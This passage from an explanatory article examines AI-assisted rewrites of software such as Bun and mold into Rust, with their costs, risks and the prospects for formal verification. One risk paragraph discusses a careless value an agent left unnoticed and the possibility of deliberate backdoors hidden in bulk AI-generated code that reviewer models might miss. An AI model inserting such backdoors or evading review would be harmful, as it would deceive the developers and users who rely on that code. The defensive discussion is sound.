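The best independent evidence of a benefit comes from Prisma, a database company that runs customers' programs on Bun. Its engineers cite a test that reads the same stored file repeatedly in a container with 1 GiB of memory. The last Zig release used more and more memory until the system killed it, while the Rust version levelled off at about 118 MiB over 4,096 reads. In Prisma's own tests, the Rust version also recovered its database connections after a pause, whereas the earlier versions got stuck. The engineers claim an improvement only for the failures they tested, and say the unsafe code still needs auditing.

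Anthropic had been shipping the Rust version inside its coding tool, Claude Code, since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

### Other ports and larger plans

The developers of mold, a tool that combines compiled files into a finished program, moved it from C++ to Rust in 2026. Linuxiac's *mold 3.0 High-Speed Linker Rewritten in Rust* reports that corrupted input files could make the old version read outside its memory, whereas the new version stops at the faulty operation. The article doesn't mention AI. The developers say the new version is about as fast as the old one, but Root.cz's *Rychlý linker Wild 0.11 umí jaderné moduly a WASM* reports tests by a rival project in which the Rust version was about 10% slower.

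Companies rarely publicise ports they have abandoned, so public reports are a poor guide to how often such projects fail.

The most ambitious public proposal is Bradley and Sastry's *The Great Refactor*, from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It calls for a dedicated research organisation that would use AI to move 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. The project would target widely used libraries with few resources and a history of severe vulnerabilities. *The Great Refactor* cites estimates that about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code stem from memory errors.

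IFP argues that the market won't do this work because companies have reasons to secure their own code, but nobody is responsible for securing the shared libraries that thousands of companies use. According to daily.dev's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, the project needs $100 million from governments or private donors. The summary also says that AI can reliably translate only up to about 5,000 lines, with human oversight.

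Bun was more than 100 times that size, but its files averaged only 370 lines, and agents translated them separately. Testing is a bigger difference, since Bun has over a million checks and a library with few resources may have hardly any. Differential testing against the old C library could make up for some of the missing tests.

Microsoft has a similar goal for its own code. In December 2025, Galen Hunt, a senior engineer there, advertised a job on a research project to "eliminate every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030". Windows Central's *My goal is to eliminate every line of C and C++* quotes his target rate of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". The project uses conventional algorithms to map how the parts of a large codebase depend on each other and to guide AI agents as they change the code.

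Some readers took the advertisement to mean that AI would rewrite Windows. Thurrott's *Microsoft to Replace All C/C++ Code With Rust by 2030*, for example, predicted that Microsoft would use AI to rewrite the Windows kernel. ITPro's *‘1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code’* reports that a senior Microsoft engineer denied any such plan after a backlash on social media. Briefly's *The great programming transformation* quotes the correction: "Windows is not being rewritten in Rust with AI."

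Bun's port averaged about 1.5 million lines a month up to the merge, which beat Hunt's target. If the period is extended to the stable release, 109 days after the start, the rate falls to about 147,000 lines a month, and several people had worked on Bun by then. The lower rate understates the speed of the port because the team was also adding features, but it's closer to what a company would experience.

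In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, a critic calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise millions of lines of code in months. He worries that company boards will believe it and put off modernising their old systems while they wait for such engineers.

### What a rewrite costs

The table compares the available cost figures. The sources don't price labour, so the first row assumes that an engineer costs $250,000 a year.

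| Method | Project | Lines of original code | Reported cost | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Bun, Sumner's guess | 535,496 | 3 engineers for a year | $1.40 |
| AI, with only the compiler's feedback | libgit2's example program | 112,000 | $2,500 | $0.02 |
| AI with tests | Reboot's six interpreters | 6,332 to 23,271 | $463 to $1,782 | $0.06 to $0.11 |
| AI with tests | Bun | 535,496 | $165,000 | $0.31 |
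| AI, planned | Great Refactor | 100 million | $100 million | $1.00 |
| AI with proof | R2C2's short programs | 13 on average | $2.91 for the proof | $0.22 |

Sumner's guess for hand translation works out to only about 36 seconds per line, including testing and repair. That seems optimistic even for a mechanical port by engineers who know the code. Translating by hand would therefore probably have taken longer than he guessed, making the saving larger. But he says the team would never have spent a year on a rewrite, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs in Zig.

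The $165,000 for Bun is the price of the tokens used before the merge, at Anthropic's public rates. The agents read about 113 tokens for every token they wrote, mostly text the system had already processed and could reuse at a lower price. The figure excludes Sumner's time and the work done in the 14 weeks between the merge and the stable release. In the first eight of those weeks, the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing.

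The cheaper translations in the table are also less finished, because the libgit2 program needed repairs before it worked and Reboot's interpreters failed many of the new tests.

The cost of translating a large program with a proof is unknown, and the cost per line for AI with proof is a misleading guide to it. At 22 cents a line, a proof for all of Bun would cost $120,000, less than the translation itself. But the time per line doubled when Kim and colleagues moved from short programs to the 312-line image library, and at the library's rate an agent would need nearly four years for a program of Bun's size. It would also need a tool that doesn't exist, because R2C2 can't check a whole program or unsafe Rust. At the rate of the original seL4 proof, half a person-day per line, hardly anyone could afford a proof for a large program.

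### The risks of replacing working software

**Undocumented behaviour.** Users depend on things that a program was never designed to do. If a text file in a 16-bit encoding had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version of Bun ignored the last byte. The Rust version crashed on such files until the team restored the old behaviour. Tests rarely cover cases that nobody thought of, but a trial release can expose them before most users switch. Bun's Rust version was available as a preview for several weeks before its stable release.

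**New logic errors.** Memory safety doesn't prevent logic errors like the vanishing `debug_assert!` call. Many of these errors follow a pattern, so once someone finds one, agents can search the rest of the code for others like it. This doesn't help with errors that occur only once.

**Code that nobody understands.** The port added more than a million lines, more than one person could read in 11 days. Sumner read a lot of the code and otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. Piirainen counts 15,800 commits from Bun's bot in one month and 790 from Sumner in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Sumner replies that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand such a close translation, and Prisma's engineers found the Rust code easier to contribute to. Sumner's argument is convincing for the translated code, but it will apply to a smaller share of the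 code as agents add features that never existed in Zig.

**Two versions to maintain.** Bun's last Zig release came out on 12 May, 100 days before its first stable Rust release. Sumner had first promised the new release for 7 July. During the wait, users could stay on a version with known bugs or try a preview. Prisma had been maintaining its own patched copy and chose the preview. The port also split the project, and OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* describes two groups continuing the Zig code separately. A year-long rewrite by hand would have meant maintaining two versions for much longer.

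**Too few Rust maintainers.** The IEEE Spectrum summary lists the shortage of Rust experts as an obstacle to the Great Refactor. OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust* reports that Bun, after deciding to adopt the port, advertised for engineers with more than five years' experience in C or C++ and Rust. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), is more optimistic. He thinks Bun's port shows that projects are no longer locked into a language, since the team could move to almost any other in a week or two. If he is right, a shortage of Rust programmers matters less, but the team then depends on an AI model. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, recalls meeting Sumner when US export controls had made the model behind the port unavailable.

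**Build tools and hardware.** Anyone who builds mold from source now needs Rust 1.95 or later as well as a C compiler, and the old build options are gone. This can exclude users of older systems and of unusual processors that C supports but Rust doesn't. They can keep using the last C++ release, but only for as long as someone fixes its security bugs. Builds may also become slower. Kelley reports that the Zig compiler's roughly 600,000 lines build from scratch in 16 seconds, and he asks for Bun's build time, which Sumner's account doesn't give.

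**Careless or hostile changes in bulk output.** An agent left a temporary value of 64 in Bun's code where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded. A comment marked the value as a stand-in, but neither the reviewing agents nor the tests caught it. A deliberate backdoor would have no such comment to alert reviewers. A reviewer model from a different developer might help, because two copies of one model can overlook the same things. A refinement proof would give better protection, except against a backdoor triggered only by inputs for which the original's behaviour is undefined.

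### Hardening old code or rewriting part of it

A team can also make its existing code safer without changing languages. Compilers can add run-time checks to C, and a sandbox can limit the damage when an attacker takes control of one part of a program. These measures are much cheaper than a rewrite and leave the program's behaviour mostly unchanged, but they tend to detect or contain memory errors instead of preventing them.

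Bun's team had already tried some of this. Sumner says the team tested every code change with a tool that detects many memory errors, and fuzzed Bun around the clock. Kelley disputes the fuzzing claim, saying Bun's developers had told Zig's team they weren't doing any. On Linux and macOS, Bun also shipped with Zig's bounds checks turned off. Turning them on would have been easy, but it could have stopped at most two of the 13 bugs on Sumner's list. The other 11 involved threads or when to free memory, which bounds checks don't cover.

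Kelley argues more broadly that teams get rid of bugs by spending time on them, whatever the language. He cites TigerBeetle, whose developers also use Zig. Sumner replies that a style guide depends on people following it, whereas a compiler rejects every violation it can detect. Piirainen suggests that Bun could have put the same AI effort into improving the Zig code. A fair test would be to spend another $165,000 on the last Zig release and compare its remaining bugs with those in the rewrite.

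A team that keeps its C code can also prove parts of it free of crashes, as Anthropic did for 123 libraries. This gives a stronger guarantee than hardening, but the team has to update the proofs with nearly every release.

Between hardening and a full rewrite, a team can write only new code in Rust, or replace only the parts most exposed to attack. An image decoder is a good candidate for replacement because it reads untrusted files, has a published format to test against, and exchanges only simple data with the rest of the program. The Great Refactor would partially rewrite many C programs in this way, since they could keep their own code and call the new Rust libraries.

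Partial rewriting works less well when old and new code share a lot of data. Each boundary between the languages needs unsafe code, and developers must agree on which side frees each piece of memory. Sumner rejected an incremental port of Bun because he thought the temporary connecting code it required would make the work painful and might never be removed. His reasoning makes sense for Bun, where memory management affected most of the program, but applies much less to a self-contained decoder.

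A partial rewrite in Rust can also be a first step, since it gives a company engineers who know the language and evidence from its own products before it rewrites more. The messaging company Discord has used Rust for some of its software since 2018, and Cybernews' *Discord ditches Electron for Rust to cut RAM usage* reports that the company is now moving its desktop and mobile apps to Rust.

### Will cheap proofs make verification common?

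Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software development. His three reasons were that proofs are about to become much cheaper, that AI-written code needs them because people would otherwise have to review it all, and that the precision of a proof checker makes up for the unreliability of language models. He imagines developers no longer reading AI-written code, just as few people now read the machine code a compiler produces. He thinks the remaining obstacle may soon be cultural rather than technical.

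Later events support much of this. Claude wrote its proofs about existing libraries in a few weeks, and Bun's port shows that AI can quickly produce more code than anyone can review.

Lean's official kernel accepted false proofs several times in 2026. This undermines his assumption that getting an invalid proof past the checker is virtually impossible because the checker is a small program that is itself verified. Even a perfect checker would not answer Keles's objection to the size of the trusted base.

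Another objection is economic and follows from Kleppmann's own account of why verification stayed rare. If users bear most of the cost of bugs, developers have little reason to pay for proofs, even cheap ones. AI is also making the alternatives cheaper. Bun's new fuzzing system had run its parsers 100 billion times by July and led to about 15 proposed fixes, many written by an AI agent. A team that can find bugs this easily may see little need for a proof that none remain.

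Specifications are a harder problem. Bun aims to behave like Node.js, the most widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, and its developers measure progress with Node's own tests. The Bun team's *Bun 1.4* (2026) reports that Bun now passes 3,743 of Node's test files. A full specification would have to define the correct behaviour of hundreds of functions, including oddities that other software relies on. Nobody has written one, so Sumner's team had no full specification to prove Bun against, even with a leading model available and proofs getting cheaper.

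Verification is more likely to spread first where a specification already exists and bugs do serious damage. Cryptographic code such as Microsoft's SymCrypt meets both conditions. File formats and network protocols are the next most obvious candidates, and many of the libraries that handle them are the kind the Great Refactor aims to translate.
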